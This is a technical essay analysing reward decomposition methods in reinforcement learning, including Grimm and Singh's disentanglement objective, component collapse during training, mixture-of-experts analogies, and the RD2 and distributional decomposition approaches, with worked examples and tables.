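The corridor is a problem because its layout makes independence impossible. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (Alver and Precup, 2021) gives a condition that separates such cases from the fork. It applies to features of a task, such as picking up an item of a certain type, that are each either zero or a fixed positive amount. A set of features is independent if none of them is positive on the first step and if, from every starting state, some path visits all the states where one feature is positive and none of the states where the others are. The rewards in the fork meet the path requirement, but those in the corridor do not, because no path reaches B without passing A.

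Even where such paths exist, an agent may not take them. Alver and Precup tested this in a 10 × 10 grid with randomly placed red and green items. They trained policies with a positive weight on one type of item and a weight of zero on the other. In an example state, these policies had clearly non-zero cross-values, since a weight of zero gives no incentive to avoid the other items. When that weight was negative instead, the cross-values came very close to zero.

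A positive cross-value can thus have two causes: the environment may force an agent to collect both rewards, or the agent may be indifferent to the second reward. J_independent does not distinguish between them. One could remove the effect of indifference by training each component's policy to avoid the other components, as Alver and Precup do, but this would not help in the corridor. With a small penalty for collecting the other component, the agent pursuing A would stop at A, and the separate components would reliably score 1. The policy for the zero component would avoid all reward and stay at the start, so the all-in-one split would reliably score 2.

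Avoiding unwanted items was useful for a different reason. Alver and Precup combined their policies to solve new tasks that assigned new weights to the two types. The two policies trained with negative weights did well across the tasks they tested, while the two trained with zero weights failed on tasks where one type was good and the other bad. Alver and Precup also point out that exact independence is generally impossible when the environment's transitions are random, because an agent can always end up somewhere it did not intend. A measure of degree like J_independent is more practical there than a strict requirement.

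### What own value leaves out

Own value measures how much reward a component can provide, not how much it matters for behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward trivial if all policies have equal value under it. By this definition, the zero component is trivial, but so is a constant reward in a task that never ends, because every policy collects the same amount.

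A decomposition can do well on either measure and poorly on the other. A component that gives a reward of 1 at every step has an own value of 100 when γ is 0.99, although it cannot guide any decision. Every other component's policy also gets 100 from it, so with two components its cross-value in J_independent cancels its own value in J_nontrivial, even though one would expect J_nontrivial alone to give this component no credit.

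Avoidable penalties have the opposite problem. The monster component in Monster-Treasure gives a reward of −2 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Its best policy is to avoid the monster, so if the agent can always do that, the component's own value is 0, the same as a zero component's. J_nontrivial therefore gives it no credit, even though it is half of the intended decomposition. J_independent does give it some credit, because an agent that optimizes only the treasure component will sometimes run into the monster. These collisions make the cross-value negative, and subtracting it raises the score.

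Comparing the best and worst policies for a component would avoid both problems. The gap between them is zero for a constant reward and positive for a penalty that only some policies avoid. Grimm and Singh did not need this comparison in their Atari experiments because they clipped all rewards to between 0 and 1, which left no penalties to assign.

### How different the policies must be

Grimm and Singh's first theorem concerns the discounted visitation frequencies of the component policies, meaning the share of discounted time an agent spends in each state. The total variation distance δ between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. It is 0 if the policies spend the same share of time in every state, and 1 if they visit no states in common.

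Suppose that the total reward is never negative and never exceeds R_max. If, from some starting state, the own value of component i exceeds the amount of i collected under πⱼ by more than C, then

δ ≥ (1 − γ)C / (2R_max).

The proof takes a few lines. Let Nᵢ(s) and Nⱼ(s) be the expected discounted numbers of visits to state s under πᵢ and πⱼ. A component's value is the sum, over all states, of its reward in each state times the number of visits. The gap is therefore

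Uᵢ(πᵢ) − Uᵢ(πⱼ) = Σ Rᵢ(s) [Nᵢ(s) − Nⱼ(s)].

No component gives a reward above R_max in any state, so the gap is at most R_max times the sum of the absolute differences in discounted visits. Discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) under any policy, so the sum of the differences equals 2δ/(1 − γ), and rearranging gives the bound.

The guarantee is weak. Grimm and Singh used γ = 0.99, and clipping made R_max equal to 1. If C = 1, meaning that pursuing component i yields one more full reward than pursuing j, the bound is 0.005. Since the components are non-negative, only states that πᵢ visits more often than πⱼ can contribute to the gap, which removes the factor of 2 and raises the bound to 0.01. Even this bound is weak. Discounted time at γ = 0.99 totals 100 steps, and two policies can differ by one reward while spending 99% of that time in the same states.

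Larger gaps give better guarantees, but the bound as stated can never exceed ½, because no gap can exceed R_max/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the maximum reward at every step. The theorem does not prove Grimm and Singh's concluding claim that the optimal policies for independently obtainable rewards "occupy non-overlapping states". The claim is false in the fork, where the components are perfectly independent but both policies begin in the same state.

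Grimm and Singh also mapped where rewards from each component occurred in three Atari games, using the position of the player's character or, in the shooting game Assault, its laser. Different components generally produced reward in different parts of the screen, most clearly when there were few components. Grimm and Singh consider this consistent with the theorem. The maps are evidence that the learned components depend on location, but they come from an agent acting at random for 100,000 steps. They show where each component produces reward, not where its optimal policy goes, so they do not test the theorem directly.

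### Why the best decomposition tends not to share rewards

A decomposition is saturated if each rewarding state's reward all goes to one component. Grimm and Singh prove in their second theorem that, with equal weights and under a further condition, the decomposition with the highest J_disentangled is saturated.

The argument starts from any decomposition into fractions of a non-negative reward and improves it in two steps:

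1. Keep the policies fixed, and give each state's whole reward to the component whose policy visits that state most. J_nontrivial cannot fall, because each reward now counts toward the policy that collects it most often.
2. Replace each policy with the best one for its new component. This can only raise the own values further.

Let G be the total gain in J_nontrivial. Because J_disentangled equals 2 J_nontrivial − T, the score changes by 2G minus the change in T. Grimm and Singh call the absolute change in T the sensitivity, S, and require it to be "sufficiently small". For the proof to hold, S must be no more than 2G. If reassigning the rewards leads to policies that collect much more reward overall, the cross-values may rise by more than the own values, and the proof no longer holds.

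The gain can also be zero. In the corridor, the policies for A and B both pass A once, so J_nontrivial is the same whichever component holds A's reward. This is why the score there stayed at 1 as λ increased. Saturated decompositions can therefore tie with ones that share a reward, although Grimm and Singh describe the improvement in the first step of their proof as strict.

More importantly, putting the whole reward into one component is also saturated, since no state's reward is shared. The proof can even produce this split. Suppose we start from an equal split in which all the components follow the same optimal policy. Every state is then a tie, and the proof breaks ties in favor of the component with the lowest number, so the improved decomposition gives component 1 the whole reward.

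Grimm and Singh measured how saturated their learned decompositions were by taking the largest component's share of the reward in a state and rescaling it so that an equal split scores 0 and a saturated one scores 1. The average scores ranged from 0.940 to 0.995 across Pacman, Seaquest and Assault, with two, three, five or eight components. Even at the lowest score, for Seaquest with five components, the largest component held about 95% of the reward on average.

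Grimm and Singh take these scores as a sign that the theorem holds in practice, though the experiments did not use the equal weights it assumes. The scores show that the method rarely divides a single reward among components, but not that it assigns different rewards to different components, because a decomposition that put all the reward in one component and left the other seven empty would also score a perfect 1.

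## How does a component collapse to zero in training, and what prevents it?

Grimm and Singh can use J_disentangled to rank finished decompositions, but they also need a way to find one that scores well. They train the components and their policies together, and each depends on the other. A component that loses most of its reward early in training tends to lose the rest, even in an environment where separate components would clearly score higher.

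### The training algorithm

Two kinds of neural network learn at the same time. The reward network takes a state and outputs a number Fᵢ(s) for each component. A softmax function turns these numbers into shares:

wᵢ(s) = exp(Fᵢ(s)) / [exp(F₁(s)) + … + exp(Fₙ(s))]

Component i receives the reward Rᵢ(s) = wᵢ(s)R(s). Each component also has a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns action values by Q-learning, and the component's policy is to take the action with the highest value. Training repeats four steps:

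1. The agent picks a component at random and follows its DQN until the episode ends, with some random exploratory moves. A memory shared by all the DQNs stores the results.
2. Each DQN trains on a sample from this memory. The algorithm first replaces the stored rewards with the current rewards of that DQN's component, so a DQN can learn from experience gathered under another component's policy.
3. The algorithm draws 32 states from the memory, resets the environment to each one, and runs every component's policy from there for 10 steps. The component rewards along these rollouts give estimates of all the own values and cross-values.
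4. Holding the policies fixed, the algorithm adjusts the reward network slightly in the direction that raises the score.

The DQNs update every 4 steps of play and the reward network every 20, for 10 million steps in total. In the theory, every component always has its optimal policy. In practice, the policies lag behind, because retraining them all to optimality after each small change in the components would take far too long.

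The resets require a lot of simulation. With eight components, one update of the reward network needs at least 256 rollouts, or 2,560 simulated steps, for every 20 steps of ordinary play. This is probably why each rollout lasts only 10 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, 10 steps cover less than a tenth of total discounted time, and the reward network learns nothing from rewards that a policy would reach later. The short rollouts do no harm on a 5 × 5 grid, where every corner is at most eight moves away. They could matter more in an Atari game, although some of the states drawn from memory will be close to a reward.

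### Three runs on the same grid

In the grid with a reward in each corner, four components should end up with one corner each. Grimm and Singh show three runs, and only one produced this result. In another, one component got all four corners and the other three became trivial. In the remaining run, one component got three corners, a second got the last corner, and two became trivial.

The two collapsed runs failed early in training. Their scores dropped when components became trivial, while the successful run's score kept rising. Grimm and Singh take this as a sign that the score is a useful indicator of quality. It is on this grid, because an agent can visit one corner without passing through the others. But in the corridor, where one reward lies behind the other, the score can rise when a component collapses to zero.

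Grimm and Singh picked the three runs to illustrate different outcomes and did not report a failure rate, so the runs do not show how common collapse is.

### Why an empty component stays empty

One explanation for collapse is a feedback loop between a component's policy and the reward network. The policy can learn to collect reward only if the component contains some reward, and the network assigns reward to the component only if the policy collects it. If the component becomes trivial before its policy has learned anything, the component can get stuck at zero.

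The mathematics of step 4 shows how this works. Take a state with reward R, and let Nᵢ be the discounted number of times that component i's policy visits it. With equal weights and fixed policies, the slope of the score with respect to Fᵢ at that state is

2R · wᵢ · (Nᵢ − N̄), where N̄ = w₁N₁ + … + wₙNₙ.

A component gains share in a state if its policy visits that state more often than the average across policies, weighted by each component's current share. Otherwise it loses share. This rule is not in the paper, but it follows from the score and the softmax.

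In the fork, the left exit gives reward A and the right exit gives reward B. Suppose both components start with half of each reward. Component 1's policy has learned to leave the start, going left 60% of the time and right 40%, while component 2's policy still stops at the start. The slope is then +0.3 at A and +0.2 at B for component 1, and −0.3 and −0.2 for component 2. Component 1 takes over both rewards only because its policy learned sooner, although the best decomposition would give B to component 2.

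The factor wᵢ makes a collapse hard to undo. With two components, the slope is proportional to w₁w₂, which is 0.25 when the shares are equal and about 0.01 when one has fallen to 1%. Even if component 2's policy later began to visit B, F₂ would at first rise about 25 times more slowly than from an equal start. Its share would grow more than 600 times more slowly, because the softmax that converts F₂ into a share introduces the factor w₁w₂ again. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that gradient ascent on any expectation under a softmax must be sensitive to the starting parameters. Grimm and Singh train the reward network with Adam, which rescales small gradients, so the slowdown in their experiments may be less severe than this calculation suggests.

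A softmax share can never be exactly zero, and in theory a tiny share should not harm the policy. Multiplying a reward by 0.01 does not change the optimal policy, so a component with 1% of every reward has the same optimal policy as the whole reward. But a DQN only approximates action values. When the true differences between actions are a hundred times smaller than usual, the network's errors can easily outweigh them and make the policy nearly arbitrary. This kind of collapse is therefore a failure of learning, and it can happen even where the objective would penalize the result.

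### The same feedback in mixtures of experts

A similar loop occurs in mixture-of-experts models. These neural networks contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which experts process each input, usually with a softmax. *Robust Experts* (2025) describes the "dying expert" phenomenon, in which an expert that the router rarely selects at the start gets little or no training signal, while the experts it does select improve and receive still more of the input.

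Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, models load imbalance between two experts with one score each. Every time the router selects an expert, that expert's score rises a little, and both scores decay over time. Equal shares are stable if the strength of this reinforcement is less than twice the decay rate times the softmax temperature, which controls how strongly a difference in scores affects the choice. Above that threshold, any small difference grows until one expert dominates.

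For example, when the decay rate and temperature are both 1, the reinforcement threshold is 2. At a reinforcement of 3, Kiselev's equations give final shares of about 93% and 7%. A mild bias toward the weaker expert would not reverse this, because the state in which the stronger expert dominates disappears only when the bias exceeds about 0.42. This would explain why an imbalance can persist after the small accident that caused it has passed.

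Expert collapse in a router is only partly comparable to component collapse in reward decomposition. A router's experts compete for inputs, whereas reward components compete for reward through policies that take time to learn. But in both systems, the part that is already ahead receives more inputs or reward, so a safeguard has to weaken that feedback early enough or strongly enough to prevent collapse.

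### Weights that protect the weakest component

Grimm and Singh's safeguard is to give more weight to the own values of weak components. They leave the weight of every cross-value at 1 and multiply the own value Uᵢ of component i by

αᵢ = 10 · exp(−2Uᵢ) / [exp(−2U₁) + … + exp(−2Uₙ)].

The weights add up to 10, and the component with the smallest own value gets the largest weight. Grimm and Singh call this a softened minimum, because the objective mostly rewards raising the lowest own value. They report that this weighting made trivial components much less common and gave the most stable training of the options they tried.

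In the corridor, the all-in-one split has own values of 2 and 0. The full component gets a weight of 0.18, and the remaining 9.82 goes to the empty component, where it multiplies 0. The weighted own values add up to 0.36, and any cross-values reduce the score further. The separate components each have an own value of 1 and a weight of 5, so their weighted own values total 10, and subtracting their cross-values leaves a score of 8 or 9.

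The table compares the scores before and after weighting. The ranges reflect what a policy does when it has nothing left to gain.

| Task | Decomposition | Equal weights | Softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, A = B = 1 | Separate | 0 to 1 | 8 to 9 |
| | Equal split | 0 | 8 |
| | All in one | 0 to 2 | −1.64 to 0.36 |
| Fork, A = B = 1 | Separate | 2 | 10 |
| | Equal split | 0 | 4 |
| | All in one | 0 to 1 | 0.19 to 1.19 |
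| Fork, A = 1, B = 3 | Separate | 4 | 10.36 |
| | Equal split | 0 | 12 |
| | All in one | 0 to 3 | −2.93 to 0.07 |

The weights also penalize partial collapse. When a share λ of A's reward moves into B's component in the corridor, the equal-weight score stays at 1 for every λ below 1, assuming a policy stops once it has nothing left to gain. The weighted score is 9 − 10λ·tanh(2λ), which falls from 9 at λ = 0 to 7.8 at λ = ¼ and 5.2 at λ = ½. Under the weighted score, a learner that drifts toward the all-in-one split therefore loses score along almost the entire path.

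The weights have a more limited effect on the loop. Grimm and Singh treat them as constants when computing the gradient, so the only change to the slope formula is that (1 + αᵢ)Nᵢ replaces 2Nᵢ. If one of two components has an own value of 2 and the other is nearly empty, these multipliers are 1.18 and 10.82. The weaker component then gains share in any rewarding state that its policy visits at least about a ninth as often as the other policy does. With equal weights, its policy would have to visit the state more often than the other policy. A policy that occasionally reaches a reward can therefore keep its component from collapsing. But if the policy never reaches the reward, Nᵢ is zero and no weight can help. This fits the report that the weights made collapse less common but did not eliminate it.

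### What the weights cost

The weights favor components with equal own values, even if the rewards in the environment are unequal. If two own values differ by 1, one weight is about 7.4 times the other, and if they differ by 3, it is about 400 times the other.

The last rows of the table show where this goes wrong. One exit of the fork gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 3, and an agent can take only one exit. The separate components are perfectly independent, and with equal weights they score 4 while the equal split scores 0. With the softened minimum, the equal split scores 12 and the separate components score 10.36. Both components of the equal split have an own value of 1.5, whereas the separate components have own values of 1 and 3, and the softened minimum gives the larger one almost no weight. The equal split scores higher than the separate components once one reward is more than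 about 2.65 times the other.

Training need not end in the equal split. Once the components have separated, the policy for A never visits B, so the gradient gives A's component no share of the reward at B. The equal split can also be stable. If one component starts to receive more of the reward at B, its value rises, its weight falls, and the gradient moves reward back to the other component.

Grimm and Singh's theory does not cover this objective. Their lemma shows that the own values and cross-values add up to the total reward collected by all the policies, but only when every term has the same weight. In the corridor with policies that stop when they have nothing to gain, the weighted sum for the separate components is 10 + 1 = 11, but the two policies collect only 3. Grimm and Singh also prove that the best decomposition is saturated, meaning that each state's reward goes to a single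 component, but only with every weight set to 1. The unequal fork is a counterexample for the weights used in the experiments. It has only two saturated decompositions, ignoring the order of the components, and the equal split scores higher than both.

Clipping the Atari rewards to at most 1 made single rewards more alike, but it did not equalize own values, because one source can give rewards much more often than another. The number of components also matters. The own-value weights always add up to 10, so if all own values are equal, each has a weight of 5 with two components and 1.25 with eight. The number of cross-values, meanwhile, rises from 2 to 56.

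Mixture-of-experts models face a similar trade-off. Their designers often add a balancing term that penalizes the router for using some experts much more than others. In a small experiment by Kiselev, weak balancing barely reduced the collapse, while a penalty above some threshold reduced both the imbalance and the model's error. *E = T*H/(O+B)* (2026) reports that balancing can revive dead experts. In an image-classification run, the number of dead experts rose to 12 by epoch 10 and then fell to 4 by epoch 80. But *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) found that encouraging uniform use of experts can make training less likely to succeed, even when the true sources contribute equally. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), Wang, Mu and colleagues include a balancing term in a reward model for language models to prevent collapse.

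### Other safeguards

*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* lists "0-1 or half-half" as the naive splits to avoid and adds a term to the objective that pushes the components apart. Its network may also help prevent collapse by limiting the return each component can represent. The standard agent it builds on can represent discounted returns between −10 and 10, and the decomposed version divides this range by the number of components. With two components, neither can represent a return above 5, so a split that gives one component the whole return cannot fit the data when total returns exceed 5. When returns stay below 5, the smaller range does not prevent this split. The paper presents the smaller range as part of its set-up and does not test whether it prevents collapse.

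Another option is to give the dominant component a low weight until the weaker one has had time to develop. MacGlashan and colleagues tried this with designer-supplied components in a simulator where a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling dominated the robot's decisions, and it learned to stand still. It therefore received almost no reward for moving forward, and the estimated value of that component stayed near zero. The component's definition was fixed, so it could not collapse, but a similar feedback loop kept its estimated value low. When they started the weight of the falling penalty at 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1, the robot made significantly more progress early in training.

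A more radical solution is to define the components without policies. Lin and colleagues propose criteria that do this, so a policy that learns too slowly cannot make them fail.

### What the Atari experiments show

The best evidence that the components did not collapse is Grimm and Singh's maps of where each component produces reward in Pacman, Seaquest and Assault. A component that had collapsed would have an empty map. But the maps show each component's share of the reward in each 10 × 10 pixel square of the screen, not how much reward the square produced. A component that covered only one rarely visited corner of the screen could still look substantial.

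They also compared their policies with those from independently controllable factors (ICF), a method that doesn't use reward. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) pairs each policy with a learned feature of the state and trains them so that the policy changes its own feature but not the others. Its measure of success is selectivity, the change in one feature divided by the total change in all features. When an agent moved a small square around a 12 × 12 pixel image, the learned features tracked the square's horizontal and vertical position.

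On the grid with four rewards, ICF learned one policy for each direction, and each policy always moved that way regardless of the state. Grimm and Singh's four policies headed for the four corners. On Atari, Grimm and Singh measured the average game reward that each method's policies collected, allowing ICF two policies for every reward component. The first number in each cell is for reward decomposition and the second is for ICF.

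| Components | Pacman | Seaquest | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 194.1, 109.8 | 58.0, 4.2 | 178.1, 27.1 |
| 3 | 170.8, 92.3 | 39.1, 9.1 | 152.2, 30.3 |
| 5 | 98.2, 75.6 | 31.3, 2.4 | 136.9, 26.8 |
| 8 | 65.4, 72.2 | 21.6, 9.2 | 78.9, 36.4 |

Reward decomposition did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Grimm and Singh describe their averages as higher without mentioning the exception, Pacman with eight components. As they acknowledge, a method that uses the reward would be expected to beat one that ignores it, so the comparison is a weak test of the decomposition.

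The average per policy declines down each column. In Pacman, three policies collected a combined 512 (3 × 170.75) and eight collected 523, so five additional policies barely raised the total. Each policy may have pursued a smaller part of the reward, as intended, or some components may have been nearly empty, so their policies collected little. An average over policies cannot distinguish these cases, and Grimm and Singh do not report the values for each component.

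They also measured how much each policy's choice of action varied with the state. Their policies scored between 0.10 and 0.28, while ICF's scored at most 0.012, so ICF's policies did nearly the same thing in every state. High variation does not rule out collapse either, because the DQN of an empty component has action values close to zero. Small errors could then make a different action look best in each state, and the policy would vary a lot without optimizing any reward.

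In the last experiment, a new DQN chose one of the learned policies at each step and took that policy's action. In Seaquest and Assault, it learned faster than a DQN choosing among ordinary actions but leveled off at a lower score. When Grimm and Singh changed the games to give reward only in part of the screen, it again learned faster in both games and reached a competitive final score. More components generally led to better performance in these two games, which suggests that the additional policies were useful, but Pacman showed no consistent trend. Even in Seaquest and Assault, a policy from an empty component might help a little just by adding another action to choose from.

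For each experiment behind these results, Grimm and Singh trained four decompositions and kept the one with the highest disentanglement score. The learning curves average over four random seeds, but every seed uses the same chosen decomposition, so the spread between seeds reflects only variation in the later learning.

Selecting the best of four runs can hide a high failure rate. If each run had a 50% chance of collapsing and the score always ranked collapsed runs lower, all four would collapse only about 6% of the time, so the method would still yield a good decomposition in about 94% of experiments. Selecting the best run is a reasonable way to use an unreliable method, as long as the score ranks the runs correctly. The score does so on the grid with four corners, but it can also select the wrong run, as it does in the corridor and the unequal fork.

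### Checks that would detect collapse

The saturation score does not help here, because a fully collapsed decomposition also scores a perfect 1. The score measures how evenly the components divide each state's reward, not whether the same component gets the largest share in every state.

The same data can also be used to compute each component's share of all the reward collected. The table applies both measures to the four-component grid, assuming that the agent visits the corners equally often.

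| Decomposition | Saturation score | Share of all reward in each component |
|---|---|---|
| One corner each | 1 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| Three corners and one | 1 | 75%, 25%, 0%, 0% |
| All in one | 1 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Equal split | 0 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |

Both columns are needed to separate the four cases. When rewards can be negative, one should sum their absolute values so that gains and penalties do not cancel. The shares also depend on how the agent acts. A component for a hard-to-reach reward may have a share near zero when the agent acts at random, as it did for the maps and saturation scores, even though the component is far from trivial.

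Measuring each component's own value addresses this, because it uses a policy that seeks that component's reward. The measurement needs a baseline, such as the reward a random policy collects, since a component that gives the same reward everywhere has a high own value under any policy. It also needs rollouts much longer than 10 steps. A low result could still mean that the component is fine but the DQN failed to learn. To check, one can freeze the component, multiply it by a constant to bring it up to a normal size, and train a new DQN on it from scratch. If the new policy collects the reward, the component had content that the old policy missed.

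The remaining check is to remove a component and see whether the agent's decisions change. MacGlashan and colleagues define a component's influence as the difference between the best action with it and the best action without it, estimated from the component values. A component can have a large value and almost no influence if the agent receives that value whatever it does. In Lunar Lander, several hand-written components had little influence throughout training, and MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that these might be unnecessary or need more attention. The reward for landing had little influence very early in training and more later, so an early check could wrongly dismiss a component that the agent has yet to learn about.

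This test needs component values that all describe the same policy. Grimm and Singh's DQNs cannot provide them, because each DQN estimates values for an agent that pursues only one component. One would first have to learn the values of the finished components under the agent's actual policy, for example with drQ.

*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) applies a removal test to reward models that combine 20 experts to judge which of two responses people prefer. An expert's routing weight shows how much its scores count on a given prompt, but even an expert with a large weight has no effect on the choice if it scores both responses equally. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by the difference between the expert's two scores and remove the expert on the examples where this product is largest. On one dataset, removal changed only 1.29% of these decisions, although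 the expert had agreed with the full model on 97.4% of them. When many components favor the same response, removing one rarely changes the decision, so a low rate of change does not prove that a component has collapsed to zero.

In the extreme case, an equal split, removing one of the two identical halves leaves every decision unchanged, just as removing a zero component does. The component's share of the reward distinguishes the two cases, since the duplicate holds half of the reward and the zero component holds none.

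## How else has independence between components been defined?

Grimm and Singh's measure of independence needs a resettable environment and component policies that have already learned something. Other researchers, mostly between 2017 and 2024, have defined independence in terms of the returns an agent predicts, the features each component depends on, or what the agent can change. These definitions conflict even in simple cases, and a component that is always zero satisfies several of them.

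### Independence between returns

*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent predicts the probability of each possible return instead of only the average. The method gives each component i its own distribution over returns Zᵢ and combines the distributions by convolution. For two components,

P(Z₁ + Z₂ = v) = Σ P(Z₁ = u) · P(Z₂ = v − u), summed over all values u.

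This formula assumes that the two returns are statistically independent given the state and action. The paper acknowledges that they usually are not, but a network that modeled the dependence performed much worse.

Assuming that component returns are statistically independent affects which decompositions fit the data. Suppose a machine tosses a coin and gives a reward A of 1 for heads and a reward B of 1 for tails, so the total is always 1. If A and B are separate components, each return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and convolving their distributions gives totals of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The intended decomposition therefore fits badly. Putting the whole reward in one component fits perfectly, because both components are then constant and a constant is statistically independent of everything.

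The equal split can also fit badly. If a single coin flip decides whether the total is 2 or 0, the halves are always both 1 or both 0, but the convolution assigns probability 1/2 to a total of 1. This penalty disappears when returns are not random.

To discourage trivial splits, the method adds a divergence term. In each state, it finds the action with the highest expected Z₁ and the action with the highest expected Z₂. It then compares the distributions of the total return after each action, using the cross-entropy part of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Training pushes these distributions apart, which discourages an equal split because identical components have the same best action and therefore give identical distributions.

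Because the term compares total returns, it can miss a good decomposition. In the fork with equal rewards, the optimal policies for the separate components take different exits, but the total return is 1 either way, so the divergence is zero. In the all-in-one split, every action is optimal for the zero component, so its policy may stop and earn nothing. The total returns are then 1 and 0, and the divergence is large. The term works better when the exits give different rewards.

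The published example, from the Atari game Seaquest, is more encouraging. A submarine scores by shooting sharks and by rescuing divers and bringing them to the surface, where it also refills its oxygen. With two components, one supplied most of the reward near the surface and the other most of the reward for sharks. When the researchers let each component choose the actions, the first kept the submarine near the surface, while the second hunted sharks and soon ran out of oxygen. The second component's values probably reflected the whole agent's later actions, including going up for air, since training never ran the components' own policies.

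The method in this example learns each component's return, Zᵢ, and then computes the component's reward as Zᵢ − γZᵢ′, where Zᵢ′ is its return from the next step. A reviewer of *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* asked about moments when a component's reward jumped but the game gave no reward. The researchers traced these jumps mainly to overestimated returns.

Using two or three components, the method learned faster on six Atari games than Rainbow, the standard agent it extends. One of the games, StarGunner, has only one source of reward, yet one component attended to the upper part of the screen and the other to the lower part. Better scores and visibly different components are therefore not enough to show that a decomposition has found separate sources of reward.

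### Independence between features

Lin and colleagues dropped policies from the definition in *RD2* and asked which parts of the state each component needs. They measure information by entropy, written H, which is zero for something known in advance and larger for something harder to guess. Their definition has three steps:

1. For each component rᵢ, find every set of state variables that predicts rᵢ as well as the whole state does, given the action.
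2. Choose the set with the lowest entropy. This is the component's minimal sufficient sub-state, sᵢ.
3. Consider only decompositions in which no sub-state contains another. Among these, choose the one with the smallest total H(s₁) + … + H(sₙ).

The table applies this to Monster-Treasure. A, M and T stand for the positions of the agent, monster and treasure. For simplicity, the three positions are independent and each has an entropy of 1 unit. "Exclusive information" is H(s₁ given s₂) + H(s₂ given s₁), the information in each sub-state that the other lacks.

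| Decomposition | Sub-states | Does one contain the other? | Total information | Exclusive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | AT, AM | No | 4 | 2 |
| All in one | AMT, none | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Equal split | AMT, AMT | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| Cancelling | AMT, A | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| Leakage | AT, AMT | Yes | 5 | 1 |

The ban on containment rules out all four bad splits. It excludes the all-in-one split because every set contains the empty set. Without the ban, the all-in-one split would be preferred, since it uses the least information in total.

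A neural network cannot easily be trained under a yes-or-no ban, so Lin and colleagues replaced the ban with a training term that favors exclusive information. This term alone would favor the all-in-one split, as the last column shows. Whether it does in practice depends on how the algorithm approximates entropy.

### How RD2 learns components

RD2 gives each component a mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly each feature reaches that component. On images, the features come from a neural network, each covers a region of the screen, and the masks can change from state to state. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

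- L_sum is the squared difference between the observed reward and the sum of the predicted components.
- L_mini adds up the logarithm of each mask's total weight, which encourages small masks.
- L_div encourages the components to differ, and has two versions.

For each ordered pair of components, the first version, L_div1, adds up the excess weight on features where mask i has more weight than mask j, then takes the negative logarithm of the sum. If an empty mask has no excess over the other, the logarithm is minus infinity and the loss is infinite. Taking a separate logarithm for each pair therefore rules out empty masks, which simply adding the excesses would allow.

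L_div1 still allows trivial components because it depends on the masks, not on what the components output. A component can satisfy it by attending to an irrelevant corner of the screen and always predicting zero. A small mask weight also doesn't hide a feature, because if a mask multiplies a coordinate by 0.5, the network can double it again.

The second version, L_div2, trains an additional network to predict component i from component j's features. The loss falls as the prediction error rises. A component that is always zero is perfectly predictable, so its penalty is infinite.

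When two components add up exactly to the reward, L_div2 requires that neither component's features be enough to predict the whole reward. This is because component 1 is the total minus component 2, and component 2 is known from its own features, so the error in predicting component 1 from those features equals the error in predicting the total from them. Each of the four bad splits in the table has a component whose features include all the information, so this version penalizes them all.

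In an ablation, Lin and colleagues removed one loss at a time, and the results support the importance of this term. Without L_div2, training produced the half-and-half split, which did not speed up learning. Without L_sum, the components were effectively random and performance fell sharply. L_mini mattered mainly later in training. Its weight was a thousandth of L_div's, which may be why the method did not drift toward the all-in-one split that minimal information favors.

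### What RD2 found

On Monster-Treasure, Lin and colleagues used L_div1 and gave the algorithm only the total reward. Each cell below shows the true reward, then the prediction.

| Event | Treasure component | Monster component |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | 2, 1.85 | 0, 0.13 |
| Monster only | 0, −0.14 | −2, −1.86 |
| Neither | 0, 0.11 | 0, −0.15 |
| Both | 2, 1.92 | −2, −1.84 |

No error exceeds 0.16. The last row matters most. Its total is 0, the same as when nothing happens. RD2 distinguishes the two cases because its treasure component receives almost no information about the monster. That component has learned to predict about 2 whenever the agent reaches the treasure, and it cannot change that prediction when a collision happens at the same time.

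The Atari results are less clean. For these games, Lin and colleagues used L_div2 and two components. They show two examples of each event.

| Game and event | Reward | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpNDown, jumping on a car | 2 | 1.68, 0.34 | 1.98, 0.03 |
| UpNDown, hitting a flag | 3 | 0.13, 2.85 | 0.35, 2.78 |
| Gopher, filling a hole | 0.15 | 0.12, 0.02 | 0.11, 0.03 |
| Gopher, catching the gopher | 0.8 | 0.21, 0.61 | 0.24, 0.59 |

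In Gopher, the first component is supposed to represent filling holes, but it receives 0.21 or 0.24 of the 0.8 reward for catching the gopher, which is more than a quarter of that reward and about twice what it receives for filling a hole. An agent trained on this "hole" component alone could do better by chasing gophers. The second component attends to the gopher and receives most of the reward for catching it, so Lin and colleagues' images of what each component attends to make the split seem cleaner than the numbers do. Eight examples are too few to tell how common such leakage is.

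RD2 also learned faster than Rainbow and the distributional method. One NeurIPS reviewer of *RD2* (2020) was somewhat skeptical of the size of the improvement, partly because the choice of Atari games was unusual. Lin and colleagues answered that they had followed the earlier paper in choosing games with several sources of reward.

### What a definition based on features misses

The same reviewer called the framework "dynamics-blind", because it ignores how the agent's actions change the state. Two examples show what follows from this.

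In Grimm and Singh's grid with a reward in each corner, every corner's reward depends on the agent's horizontal and vertical position. All four components would need the same two variables, so their sub-states would contain one another and the split would not meet RD2's definition. Yet an agent can easily visit one corner without the others. In the example of the two-coin machine behind a door, the rewards depend on different coins, so they meet RD2's definition of components, even though an agent pursuing one gets the other just as often.

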